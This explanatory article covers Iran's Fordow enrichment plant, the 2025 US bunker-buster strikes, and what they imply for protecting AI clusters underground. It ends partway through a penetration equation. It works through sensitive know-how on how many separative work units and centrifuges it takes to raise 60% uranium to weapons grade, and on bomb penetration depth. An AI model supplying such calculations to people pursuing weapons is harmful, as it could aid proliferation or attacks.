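# Fordow: Iran's buried enrichment plant, the 2025 bunker-buster strikes, and what they imply for burying AI clusters

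## What was Fordow, and how does uranium enrichment work?

Fordow is an underground plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed it with its largest penetrating bombs, which have a hard, heavy case and enter the ground before they explode. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear sites, have not been back, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not given them access to any of the bombed facilities. Fordow has become a test case for whether a state can protect a strategic technology by putting it under rock. The same question now applies to AI clusters, large sets of AI chips in one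 place that work together on a model, because some strategists expect rival states to threaten them as Israel and the United States threatened Iran's enrichment plants.

### Enrichment

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, since a uranium-238 atom is slightly heavier. The plants use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas with mild heating.

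The gas goes into a centrifuge, where a hollow upright cylinder called the rotor spins inside a casing with the air pumped out (Whitaker 2019, *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for IAEA inspectors). The spin drives the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow vertical circulation then carries the richer gas to one end of the rotor and the poorer gas to the other, and fixed tubes draw them off separately.

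A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Whitaker works through an example with a separation factor of 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 1.5 times as high in the enriched stream leaving the machine as in the depleted one. Natural uranium enters at 0.71% uranium-235 and leaves at 0.87% in the enriched stream. Operators therefore connect centrifuges into a cascade. Machines in series raise the enrichment step by step, and machines in parallel handle enough gas. In the example, reaching 2.87% takes 11 stages, and a plant that makes 80 kg of this a day needs 7,896 centrifuges. Most of them sit near where the natural uranium enters, and the top stage has only 102.

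Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%. The IAEA classifies uranium as "highly enriched" from 20%, the level at which a nuclear explosive becomes possible in theory, though it would be far too heavy to be practical. Weapon designers want more than 90%. Iran had reached 60% by 2025. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, Holdren points out that 60% material could be used in a bomb, but the bomb would have to be either heavier or less powerful than one made from 93% material.

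On a scale of percentages, 60% looks like two thirds of the way to 90%. Measured by the work involved, it is nearly all of the way. Engineers measure that work in separative work units (SWU), and for a given type of centrifuge the number of machines a job needs is proportional to the SWU. The calculation starts from a "value function" for uranium in which a fraction $x$ is uranium-235:

$$V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

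The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

Here $P$ is the mass of the product, $W$ the mass of the depleted waste (the "tails"), $F$ the mass of the feed, and each $x$ the uranium-235 fraction of that stream. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from 60% uranium, with tails at 0.3%, takes 1.50 kg of feed and leaves 0.50 kg of tails. The three terms come to 1.76 + 2.90 − 0.12, or about 4.5 SWU. Making the same kilogram from natural uranium takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 SWU, so roughly 98% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60%.

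| Starting material | Mass needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 55.6 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18.5 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

The reason is that enrichment consists mostly of throwing uranium-238 away. In natural uranium about 140 atoms of it accompany each atom of uranium-235. At 5% there are 19, at 20% there are 4, and at 60% there is less than one. (A real plant would probably not strip the tails of the last step down to 0.3%. If it stopped at 20%, the step would take about 2.2 SWU and use 1.75 kg of feed, which makes the point more strongly still.)

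Holdren applies this arithmetic to Iran's stock of 60% uranium, which the IAEA put at 440.9 kg when the bombing began. Iran had already done about 55,000 SWU of work to produce it. Another 1,500 SWU would in theory turn it into 283 kg at 93%. Before the strikes, Iran's plants could together deliver an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, enough to do this last step in less than ten days. The newest Iranian centrifuges deliver perhaps 6 to 10 SWU a year each, so 150 to 250 of them could do it within a year. Iran's original plan for Fordow had about 3,000 machines in 16 cascades, or just under 190 per cascade. At that size, one or two surviving cascades of the newest centrifuges would be enough, and they fit in a small hall.

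### Why centrifuges break

A centrifuge separates better the faster it spins, so designers push the speed towards the point where the rotor material would tear apart. Holdren gives a speed of 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. According to Whitaker, the wall of a rotor made of aluminium alloy or stainless steel can move at over 350 metres a second, faster than sound in air, and stronger steels and carbon fibre allow higher speeds.

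Vibration is the other limit. A long thin rotor has resonant speeds at which a small wobble grows into a violent one, and it has to pass through them to reach working speed. Damping bearings limit the wobble. Without them, Whitaker warns, a rotor might destroy itself while speeding up. The rotor must also be straight, with an even wall, and it rests on a small pivot bearing at the bottom. An outside shock can disturb the rotor and its bearings while the machine is running at full speed.

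A power cut is also dangerous, because the rotor coasts back down through the same resonant speeds and operators can no longer control how it slows. An orderly shutdown can take days, as Energy Connects' *Key Iran Nuclear Enrichment Site of Natanz Shows No Sign of Breach* noted in June 2025. If a rotor breaks, the casing is meant to contain the debris and protect neighbouring machines, but the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025) describes failures that damage a whole cascade.

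That report concerned Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, which Israel bombed on 13 June 2025. The strikes destroyed the electrical substation, the main power supply building and the back-up generators. Three days later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the BBC that the sudden loss of power had "in great probability" severely damaged or destroyed the centrifuges in the underground halls, where the agency then saw no sign of a direct hit. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), published on 19 June, says that further satellite images indicated direct impacts on those halls as well, so nobody outside Iran can say how much of the damage came from the blackout.

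In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi told member states on 23 June 2025 that he expected "very significant damage" at Fordow, given the size of the explosive charges and the sensitivity of centrifuges to vibration, but that no one had yet been able to assess the damage underground. He was firmer later that week. The Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran's Fordow 'no longer operational,' Grossi says* quotes him as saying that the machines had stopped working "simply because of the vibration". That is a sound inference from how centrifuges work, but no inspector had seen the halls to confirm it.

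### The parts of an underground plant

The US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) defines a structure as deep if at least 20 metres of soil or rock, called overburden, cover the roof of its working space. At Fordow, that space is the hall that holds the cascades. Public sources usually put its overburden at 80 to 90 metres, but Energy Connects reported an estimate by Grossi of half a kilometre.

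People and equipment reach the hall through tunnels. Each tunnel opens on the mountainside at a portal, usually with blast doors behind it. One typical site in the National Research Council's study, a missile tunnel under 120 metres of rock, has two entrances and steel-lined concrete doors a metre thick. The hall also needs electricity, as well as ventilation shafts or ducts to the surface to bring in fresh air and remove heat. Strategic sites of this kind typically have spare ventilation and power systems in case an attacker destroys the main ones.

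An enrichment plant is easy to power. Modern commercial centrifuges use 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to Holdren. At that rate, running Iran's entire pre-war capacity would have taken less than 2 megawatts on average. Iran's older centrifuges probably need more, but the total is still tiny compared with the demand of a large AI cluster.

All of these parts give an attacker a choice between structural destruction and functional defeat. Structural destruction means collapsing or blasting the hall, so that the owner must dig a new one. Functional defeat means stopping what the facility does while the hall stays standing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tunnel Complexes in Visor* describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory request for ideas that used "functional defeat" more loosely, to mean denying or disrupting the enemy's use of a buried site "for some period of time", if not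 destroying it outright. The request's sample target was a command post in a granite mountain with two portals.

In 2005 the National Research Council concluded that only nuclear weapons could destroy targets deep underground, though an attacker might degrade a site's function without destroying it. The bomb the United States used on Fordow entered service later, and whether it can destroy a hall this deep is disputed.

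Functional defeat covers a wide range of outcomes. Rubble in a portal may take the owner days or weeks to clear. A cut power line is a minor problem if the generators inside still run. Wrecked centrifuges are much worse because the owner has to make new ones. Strikes in June 2025 also hit two sites, at Karaj and in Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts. None of this destroys the uranium already enriched, which can stay in its containers until someone digs it out.

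### Fordow among Iran's sites

Fordow was a small plant. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025) lists 16 installed cascades there at the end of May 2025, of which 13 were running, compared with 102 in the main underground plant at Natanz. The main Natanz plant enriched uranium only to 5%, while Fordow and a smaller pilot plant at Natanz enriched it up to 60%. Grossi called Fordow Iran's main location for enriching to 60%. This split follows from the arithmetic above, because early enrichment needs thousands of machines, while the politically sensitive last stage needs few enough for Iran to put under a mountain.

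Isfahan, the third site, converted uranium into the forms that the other plants and the reactors needed, and Iran stored enriched material in tunnels there. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026.

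The main dates are these:

- **2006:** Iran starts building the plant at a former Revolutionary Guard base.
- **21 September 2009:** Iran discloses it to the IAEA, after Western intelligence services had found it.
- **December 2011:** Enrichment begins at Fordow.
- **January 2016:** The nuclear deal that Iran and the world powers signed in 2015 takes effect. It bars enrichment at Fordow for 15 years.
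- **May 2018:** The United States leaves the deal.
- **January 2021:** Iran resumes enrichment to 20% at Fordow.
- **13 June 2025:** Israel opens a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran.
- **22 June 2025:** The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.
- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel go to war with Iran again. Nuclear facilities come under attack in this war too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.
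- **19 November 2026:** At an IAEA board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". As Murphy reports, the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor.

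## Why did Iran put centrifuges under a mountain?

Iran had watched Israel destroy Iraq's nuclear programme from the air in June 1981, in a surprise raid on the Osirak reactor just outside Baghdad. Israel had tried sabotage first. According to Ronen Bergman's *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (The New York Times, 2012), agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, blew up equipment for the reactor's cooling system in a French port in April 1979. The damage was repaired a year later, and Israel turned to bombing once France had delivered enriched fuel for the reactor. Bergman writes that Iran learned from Iraq's experience to disperse its facilities across the country.

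Iran built its first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, underground and in secret, but the secrecy failed in 2002. Bergman reports that American, British and Israeli intelligence found the site, and that some Israeli officials wanted to bomb it at once. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon did not authorise an attack. Instead, an Iranian opposition group used leaked information to reveal the plant publicly, and IAEA inspectors soon visited it.

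Iran's enemies now knew where to aim if they attacked Natanz, and inspectors would notice if Iran tried to make weapons-grade uranium there. A second plant, hidden and under more rock, would help with both problems, so people who agree on most of the facts about Fordow still disagree about what it was for.

### The disclosure

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to 5%. In the letter, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes, Iran justified the decision by citing its right to protect sensitive sites with "passive defense systems", meaning protection such as burial. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed the site publicly.

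American officials said they had watched the site for several years. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one of them said the three governments had been preparing a detailed briefing for the IAEA because they had learned that Iran knew its secret was out. Officials were more cautious in the written answers they prepared at the time. They wrote "We do not know" in the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* in reply to the question of why Iran had disclosed the site when it did.

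### Backup plant or bomb plant?

Iran gave its fullest explanation in a second letter, on 28 October. It said the government had set up "contingency centers" for various organisations as threats of attack grew. Because Natanz was among the threatened targets, Iran's Atomic Energy Organization asked the Passive Defence Organization, which was responsible for such shelters, for one of these centres so that enrichment would continue if anyone bombed Natanz. It received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reported that Ali Akbar Salehi, who then ran the Atomic Energy Organization, had already called the plant "a small version of Natanz".

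The American case against the plant rested largely on its size. In the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, President Obama said that its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme. About 3,000 centrifuges were too few to keep a power reactor fuelled; Natanz, which Iran had designed to supply its Bushehr reactor, was meant to hold 54,000. But 3,000 could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about one bomb a year, according to the written estimate, or "a bomb or two", according to the official at the briefing.

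These estimates depend heavily on how enriched the uranium is when it goes into the machines. The IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, delivers a little under 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year. At 0.9 SWU each, 3,000 of them would make about 14 kg of 90% uranium a year from natural uranium, or about 49 kg from 5% uranium. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235. At those rates, Fordow would have needed about two years to make enough for one weapon by itself, but only about seven months if Iran fed it 5% uranium from Natanz.

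Fordow was too small to be a fuel factory, but its size is weaker evidence against Iran's actual claim that it was a backup. After an attack, a small plant could keep some enrichment going and the staff in practice, though it would replace only about one eighteenth of Natanz's planned capacity. The secrecy doesn't settle the question either, because a shelter is safer if the attacker does not know about it. US intelligence did not say that Iran was building a bomb, and the officials alleged only that Iran wanted the option to build one. US intelligence still judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and it believed that the civilian Atomic Energy Organization ran Fordow, although the site was on a Revolutionary Guard base.

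Stronger evidence of a military origin emerged in 2018, when Israel seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents. In March 2019 Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, matched an archive photograph of a building site to the support area at Fordow and dated it to 2004 or earlier. Tunnel diagrams in the archive also match Fordow's entrances. The documents call the project Al Ghadir and place it within the Amad Plan, Iran's programme of the early 2000s to build five nuclear warheads for missiles. One draft order would have transferred responsibility for enriching uranium from 3% to over 90% from the Atomic Energy Organization to the Defence Ministry. Another document estimates that the plant, starting from low enriched uranium, would produce enough for at least one or two weapons a year.

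Albright and colleagues infer what Iran intended in 2009, six years after it had reorganised and cut back the Amad Plan, from what inspectors saw on their first visit that October. One of the two halls had piping suited to low enrichment. In the other, workers were tearing out the piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the feed room, where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium containers. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a weapons plant into a civilian one. Containers of highly enriched uranium have to be small to prevent an accidental chain reaction, so a feed room designed for them would be too small for containers of natural uranium.

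The IAEA's published account of the same visit mentions none of this. It says that the plant matched the design information Iran had supplied, while adding that Iran's explanation of its purpose and history needed "further clarification". Albright and colleagues concede that some evidence contradicts the inspectors' conclusion, that not everyone accepts it, and that the archive is silent on what happened to the plant after 2003. They still find it the most convincing reading. The IAEA holds the whole archive, but its comprehensive report of May 2025 did not mention Al Ghadir, an omission criticised in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). (Albright heads this Washington think tank.)

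The archive evidence that Fordow began as part of a weapons program is good, but the evidence about what Iran planned for it in 2009 is thinner. The two accounts are also compatible, because a government that wants the option of a bomb needs its plant to survive an attack even more than one that wants reactor fuel does.

### When did Iran have to declare it?

The legal dispute was over one clause, Code 3.1, in the "subsidiary arrangements" that set out how Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA works in practice. The 1976 version required Iran to report a new plant 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, an Iranian statement of the country's position, says this meant Iran could finish the building and install every centrifuge before telling anyone. In 2003 Iran accepted a modified version, which requires a state to report a plant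 as soon as it decides to build it. In March 2007 Iran announced that it would no longer apply the modified version.

The IAEA said Iran could not do that, because a state cannot change the arrangements alone. Even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it claimed, the agency said its failure to report it until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations".

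Outside lawyers and analysts disagreed about whether the subsidiary arrangements bind a state. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, argued that Iran had plainly broken them. Joyner (2010), in *The Qom Enrichment Facility*, replied that the timing of the disclosure did not clearly violate any legal obligation. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), Acton treats the arrangements as a contract between the state and the agency, while Joyner doubts that they have legal force.

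As a fallback, American officials argued that Iran had begun construction before March 2007, when even Iran accepted the modified rule. Iran's own dates were later, which suited its case. Salehi reportedly said construction began in 2008, and the October letter said late 2007.

Satellite images suggest an earlier start. The IAEA saw construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onwards. Brannan (2009), also of the Institute for Science and International Security, found no activity in an image from 10 June 2006 and renewed activity in one from 17 June 2007. Work could have resumed before or after March 2007, so these two images do not prove the American claim, but the IAEA's 2006 date supports it.

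By Iran's own reading of the law, the September letter was early. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so under the 180-day rule it owed no notice until mid-2010 at the earliest. The timing fits the American belief that Iran sent the letter because it feared exposure. The IAEA's board rebuked Iran in November 2009, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reported, but the two sides never settled the legal question. On 9 June 2025, four days before the bombing began, Grossi was still telling the board that Iran's refusal to apply the modified code was contrary to its legal obligations.

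### The price of the mountain

Building inside a mountain limited Fordow's size. According to the IAEA's 2009 report, Iran planned 16 cascades there, with about 3,000 centrifuges in total. A single unit at Natanz was about as large, with 18 cascades of 164 machines, or 2,952 centrifuges. Iran planned eight of these units for the first of Natanz's two production halls. By November 2009, Natanz already had 8,692 centrifuges installed, nearly three times Fordow's planned total.

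Fordow was also harder to modify, because making room for bigger equipment meant cutting more rock. And although it was meant to be a backup for Natanz, it depended on Natanz. Iran told the IAEA that some of Fordow's equipment had come from Natanz, and that Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. Bombing Natanz would have left Fordow running, but with nobody to service it until Iran set up workshops elsewhere.

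Better centrifuges could recover much of the lost capacity without enlarging the halls. Iran told inspectors in 2009 that it might later refit the plant with more advanced types. At 6 SWU a year each, the low end of Holdren's range for the newest Iranian machines, 3,000 centrifuges would do the work of about 20,000 IR-1s.

### The zone of immunity

Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow in December 2011. It chose to enrich to 20% there, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A month earlier, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, had told CNN that in perhaps nine months no one would be able to do anything practical about the programme, because Iran was "gradually, deliberately entering into what I call a zone of immunity" (The Forward, *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*).

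Barak argued that Iran could escape attack without building a bomb. It could first accumulate uranium, centrifuges and protected sites. Once enough of the programme was out of reach, Israel could no longer stop it by force, and Iran could decide at leisure whether to build a weapon. At first Barak stressed the number of sites and hidden elements. By early 2012 he was linking the danger to the start-up of Fordow, according to Katz's Jerusalem Post article *Barak*.

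The zone began at different times for different attackers. Bergman reported in January 2012 that Israel gave itself about nine months and the United States, with its heavier weapons, about fifteen. Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, was more confident. According to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the dispute, he told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "take out Fordow". This did not reassure Israel, because waiting meant giving up its own chance to strike and trusting another government to act later. The two governments also disagreed about when to act. Israel wanted to stop Iran before it had a protected ability to build a bomb quickly, while Obama's line was an attempt to build one.

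Shashank Joshi criticised the idea of a "zone of immunity" in *What is the zone of immunity?*, published in 2012 by RUSI, the London defence institute. He argued that Iran was already immune if the term meant that an attack could not end its programme for good. If it meant that an attack could not delay the programme enough, nobody had said how much delay was enough. Joshi also pointed out that there was almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening Fordow's defences, so the protection of the mountain could not be why the deadline was approaching.

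Iran had doubled the number of centrifuges installed at Fordow in about three months, to 2,140 by August 2012, although it was not yet running the new ones. Joshi considered two ways this might matter. More machines might survive a partly successful strike, or Iran might enrich its uranium to weapons grade and move it before anyone attacked. He doubted both, because an attacker would want to disable nearly everything anyway, and inspectors, who could arrive at two hours' notice, would probably detect enrichment to weapons grade if it took months. He concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, useful for persuading allies to tighten sanctions.

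He was probably right about its use. *Restraining an Ally* describes the period as a war scare that Israel created to gain leverage over Washington, and the United States responded by putting more pressure on both Iran and Israel. But the threat was partly real. In taped interviews that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans to strike Iran fell through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015).

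Some of Israel's most experienced intelligence officers thought the chance had already gone. Three days before he was due to step down as head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan told journalists that an attack could only delay the programme for a limited time. Rafi Eitan, another Mossad veteran, predicted that an attack would hit the entrances of the underground sites and that Iran would rebuild them within three months.

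Israel did not attack. According to Gold's *The Postponed Iranian Crisis*, Barak said late in 2012 that the matter had become less urgent because Iran had turned nearly 40% of its uranium enriched to 20% into reactor fuel. This reduced the stockpile but left the centrifuges in place under the mountain.

### From an empty plant to a full one

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two thirds of the centrifuges at Fordow. The deal allowed it to keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, in six cascades in one wing, but no uranium. Two of the cascades were to produce stable isotopes for medicine and industry, and four were to stand idle. Iran kept the halls, however, and Albright and colleagues warned in 2019 that it could resume enrichment there relatively quickly.

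Iran resumed enriching uranium at Fordow in November 2019, eighteen months after the United States left the nuclear deal. It enriched to 5% at first, then to 20% from January 2021 and to 60% from November 2022.

Early in 2023 the IAEA criticised Iran for making an undeclared change to the connection between the two cascades that produced its 60% enriched uranium. Inspectors also found trace particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7%, which Iran blamed on unintended fluctuations in the process. The IAEA later judged this explanation "not inconsistent" with its information. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) points out that the agency uses this double negative when it has too little evidence to confirm what a state says. The IAEA also installed instruments at Fordow to monitor the product's enrichment level.

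In 2024 Iran set about filling the wing that the deal had cleared, with eight cascades of IR-6s, a much more powerful centrifuge. That brought the plant to 16 cascades, the number Iran had planned in 2009. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, records what was running three days earlier:

| Machines enriching on 28 May 2025 | Arrangement | Feed | Product |
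|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 870 IR-6 | Five cascades | Natural uranium | Up to 5% |
| Up to 1,044 IR-1 | Three linked pairs of cascades | Up to 5% | Up to 20% |
| Up to 350 IR-6 | One linked pair of cascades | Up to 20% | Up to 60% |

Fordow had at most 2,264 working centrifuges, with three more IR-6 cascades installed but idle. Together, the machines covered every enrichment step from natural uranium to 60%. Fordow had 16 of the 125 full-sized cascades in Iran's three declared plants, but it made about 90% of the new 60% material. From 8 February to 16 May 2025, it produced 166.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, compared with 19.2 kg at the pilot plant at Natanz.

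The last pair of cascades had become so productive because Iran began feeding them 20% uranium instead of 5% on 5 December 2024. By the arithmetic of the earlier table, producing a kilogram of 60% uranium takes about 34 SWU from 5% feed and about 9 SWU from 20% feed. The real figures are lower because Iran did not strip the tails as thoroughly as the table assumes. After the change, Fordow's output rose to over 34 kg of uranium a month.

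Iran could not have kept this up for long without making more 20% uranium. The September issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the stock at 184.1 kg on 13 June, down 90.4 kg in four weeks. At that rate it would have run out in about eight weeks. Iran evidently planned to replenish it. In a letter of 12 June, it told the IAEA that it would use the newly filled wing to enrich uranium from 5% to 20%, and that it intended to replace the old IR-1s with IR-6s. The agency asked for details the same day. Its inspectors had last been inside Fordow on 10 June, and the bombing began on 13 June.

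## Could American or Israeli bombs reach the enrichment halls?

Outsiders estimate that Fordow's enrichment halls lie under 80 to 90 metres of rock. The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), a 30,000-pound American bomb that only the B-2 stealth bomber carries, would probably stop within 10 metres of the surface in strong rock. Its quoted penetration of 60 metres almost certainly applies to soil. Most discussion of an attack in June 2025 nevertheless compared the 60 metres with the estimated depth of the halls, which implied that one bomb would stop 20 or 30 metres short and that a second in the same hole might reach them.

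### How deep are the halls?

Outsiders estimate the depth of the halls from terrain data. They take the height of a tunnel portal from satellite measurements, assume how the tunnel runs from there to the hall, and subtract the likely height of the hall's roof from the height of the mountainside above it. *Midnight Hammer*, by bmanalysis, lists estimates of 60 to 90 metres, 80 to 100 metres, and, in one attributed to Bloomberg, about 100 metres. The main uncertainty is the tunnel's slope. If it differs by three degrees from the assumed slope, a hall 500 metres inside the mountain is 26 metres higher or lower than estimated.

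Published estimates of the height of the mountain above the plant have tended to rise. In January 2012, *Pentagon Seeks Mightier Bomb vs. Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report by Entous and Barnes, gave at least 200 feet (60 metres). By that September, the Congressional Research Service report *Israel* was using 295 feet, converted from 90 metres. Just before the American strike, Heather Williams gave about 80 metres in *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She added that Grossi, who had visited the site, thought there might be further facilities as much as half a mile down.

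Even less public information is available about the rock. Scientific American's *Why This Is the Only Bomb That Could Destroy Iran's Nuclear Bunker* (2025) mentions granite without giving a source. Joel Roskin of Bar-Ilan University told Ynet he was surprised that the site was so close to active faults. Rock near faults is usually fractured, which makes it easier to penetrate but also more likely to turn a bomb off course.

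American planners surely knew more than this. An officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon's specialists in underground targets, began studying Fordow in 2009, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025). The agency has not published what it learned.

### How a penetrating bomb works

A penetrating bomb is mostly steel. NPR's *The U.S. could use 'bunker buster' bombs in Iran* (2025) quotes an expert who calls it a misconception that such bombs rely on a large explosive charge; their hardened case sets them apart. Photographs in The War Zone's *Our Best Look Yet At The Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Bomb* show an MOP marked with a total weight of 27,125 pounds, of which 5,342 pounds, or about a fifth, is explosive. The bomb falls from high altitude, steers by satellite navigation and penetrates the ground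 by momentum alone. The case, fuze and explosive must all survive the impact.

How deep a bomb penetrates depends partly on its mass per square metre of frontal area. The MOP is 0.80 metres across, so if it weighs the full 30,000 pounds (13,600 kg), it has about 27,000 kg per square metre. In 2005 the National Research Council calculated how deep an ideal penetrating bomb weighing no more than 2,700 kg could go. That bomb's slim design gave it 25,000 kg per square metre. The MOP is five times as heavy, but by the same method it would go only about 6% deeper at the same speed.

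The benefit of the MOP's extra size is a larger explosive charge. The GBU-28, the 5,000-pound American bomb that Israel also owns, carries 630 pounds of explosive, and the MOP carries eight and a half times as much. By the usual rule of thumb, the distance at which a shock has a given strength grows with the cube root of the charge, so the MOP's shock should reach about twice as far.

A faster bomb also penetrates deeper, but a falling bomb can gain only so much speed. The National Research Council took 500 metres a second as a reasonable maximum for a bomb dropped from high altitude. The MOP's actual speed is secret, but Scientific American gives its energy on impact as 800 to 900 megajoules, which works out at 340 to 365 metres a second, slightly faster than sound.

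A long, sharp nose helps a bomb cut deeper, but a blunt one is less likely to break in hard ground. Defense Tech's *Bunker Busters Bulk Up* (2006) quotes a 2006 Aviation Week article reporting that the MOP would have a blunter nose than earlier bombs to reduce that risk.

The ground matters more than any of this. A weapon pushes soil aside but has to crack and crush rock. The National Research Council says solid rock formations with few cracks are rare, and considers variation in the ground the greatest uncertainty in predicting how deep a weapon will go and whether it will survive.

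A simple fuze sets off the bomb a fixed time after impact. In a briefing transcribed by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a longer delay lets the weapon go deeper and that planners programmed each fuze separately. Once the ground has stopped the bomb, a longer delay adds no depth. More advanced fuzes detect when the bomb passes from rock into open space, so that it explodes inside a room rather than above or below it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* describes a 2020 drop against a test tunnel with a new "smart fuze" of this type, followed by three more drops in 2021 and 2022 and two in 2024.

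An explosion underground puts far more of its energy into the ground than one on the surface. The shock can crack a hall's roof or shake the machines inside even if the bomb doesn't reach the hall. But the shock weakens quickly with distance, and fractures in the rock scatter it.

### Where "60 metres" comes from

In December 2007 the Air Force photographed a mock-up of the bomb at a base in Missouri, and the photograph's caption is the official source for the 200-foot figure. The caption, in the U.S. Air Force's *30,000-pound bomb reaches milestone*, describes a weapon meant to go "up to 200 feet underground before exploding", but doesn't specify the material. Aviation Week had already reported in 2006 that the real depth was classified but that "some analysts" put it at as much as 200 feet "through reinforced concrete and soil or sand". The U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator*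 (2015), the official fact sheet, gives no depth.

Others then specified the material. The Blaze's *Want to See What a Massive 30000 Pound Penetrator Bomb Can Do* (2012) described the goal as blasting through 60 feet of concrete and exploding 200 feet underground. Scientific American cites a Congressional Research Service briefing from the same year for the much stronger claim that the bomb can get through 200 feet of ordinary structural concrete, which withstands about 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), or of equally strong rock. CMANO-DB, a weapons database for a computer war game, gives three widely repeated figures: 61 metres of 5,000 psi concrete, 7.9 metres of 10,000 psi concrete, and 40 metres of rock.

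Those figures cannot all be right, because doubling the strength of concrete should not cut the depth by a factor of nearly eight. In *Nuclear Bunker Busters*, Schiff cites 18 metres and 2.4 metres for the same two grades of concrete and notes the same problem. Those depths are about 60 and 8 feet, so somebody may have copied the numbers in feet as metres. This is a guess, but it would explain why both of the war game's concrete figures are about 3.3 times Schiff's.

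Geoff Brumfiel, a science journalist at NPR, also traced the figure to an Air Force news story, in posts from 17 June 2025 that Hot Air's *Fordow Could Be a Tougher Nut to Crack Than Most People Think* (2025) reproduced. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* has the most careful wording. It gives a reported 60 metres "of ground", perhaps more, and cautions that there are no reliable figures for reinforced concrete.

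### One bomb in three kinds of ground

Physics can supply what the caption left out. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has dropped and fired penetrators into the ground since 1960, and its engineers fitted equations to the results. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, gives the latest version. For impacts faster than about 60 metres a second, in metric units, it is:

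$$D = 0.000018\; S\, N \left(\frac{m}{A}\right)^{0.7} (V - 30.5)$$

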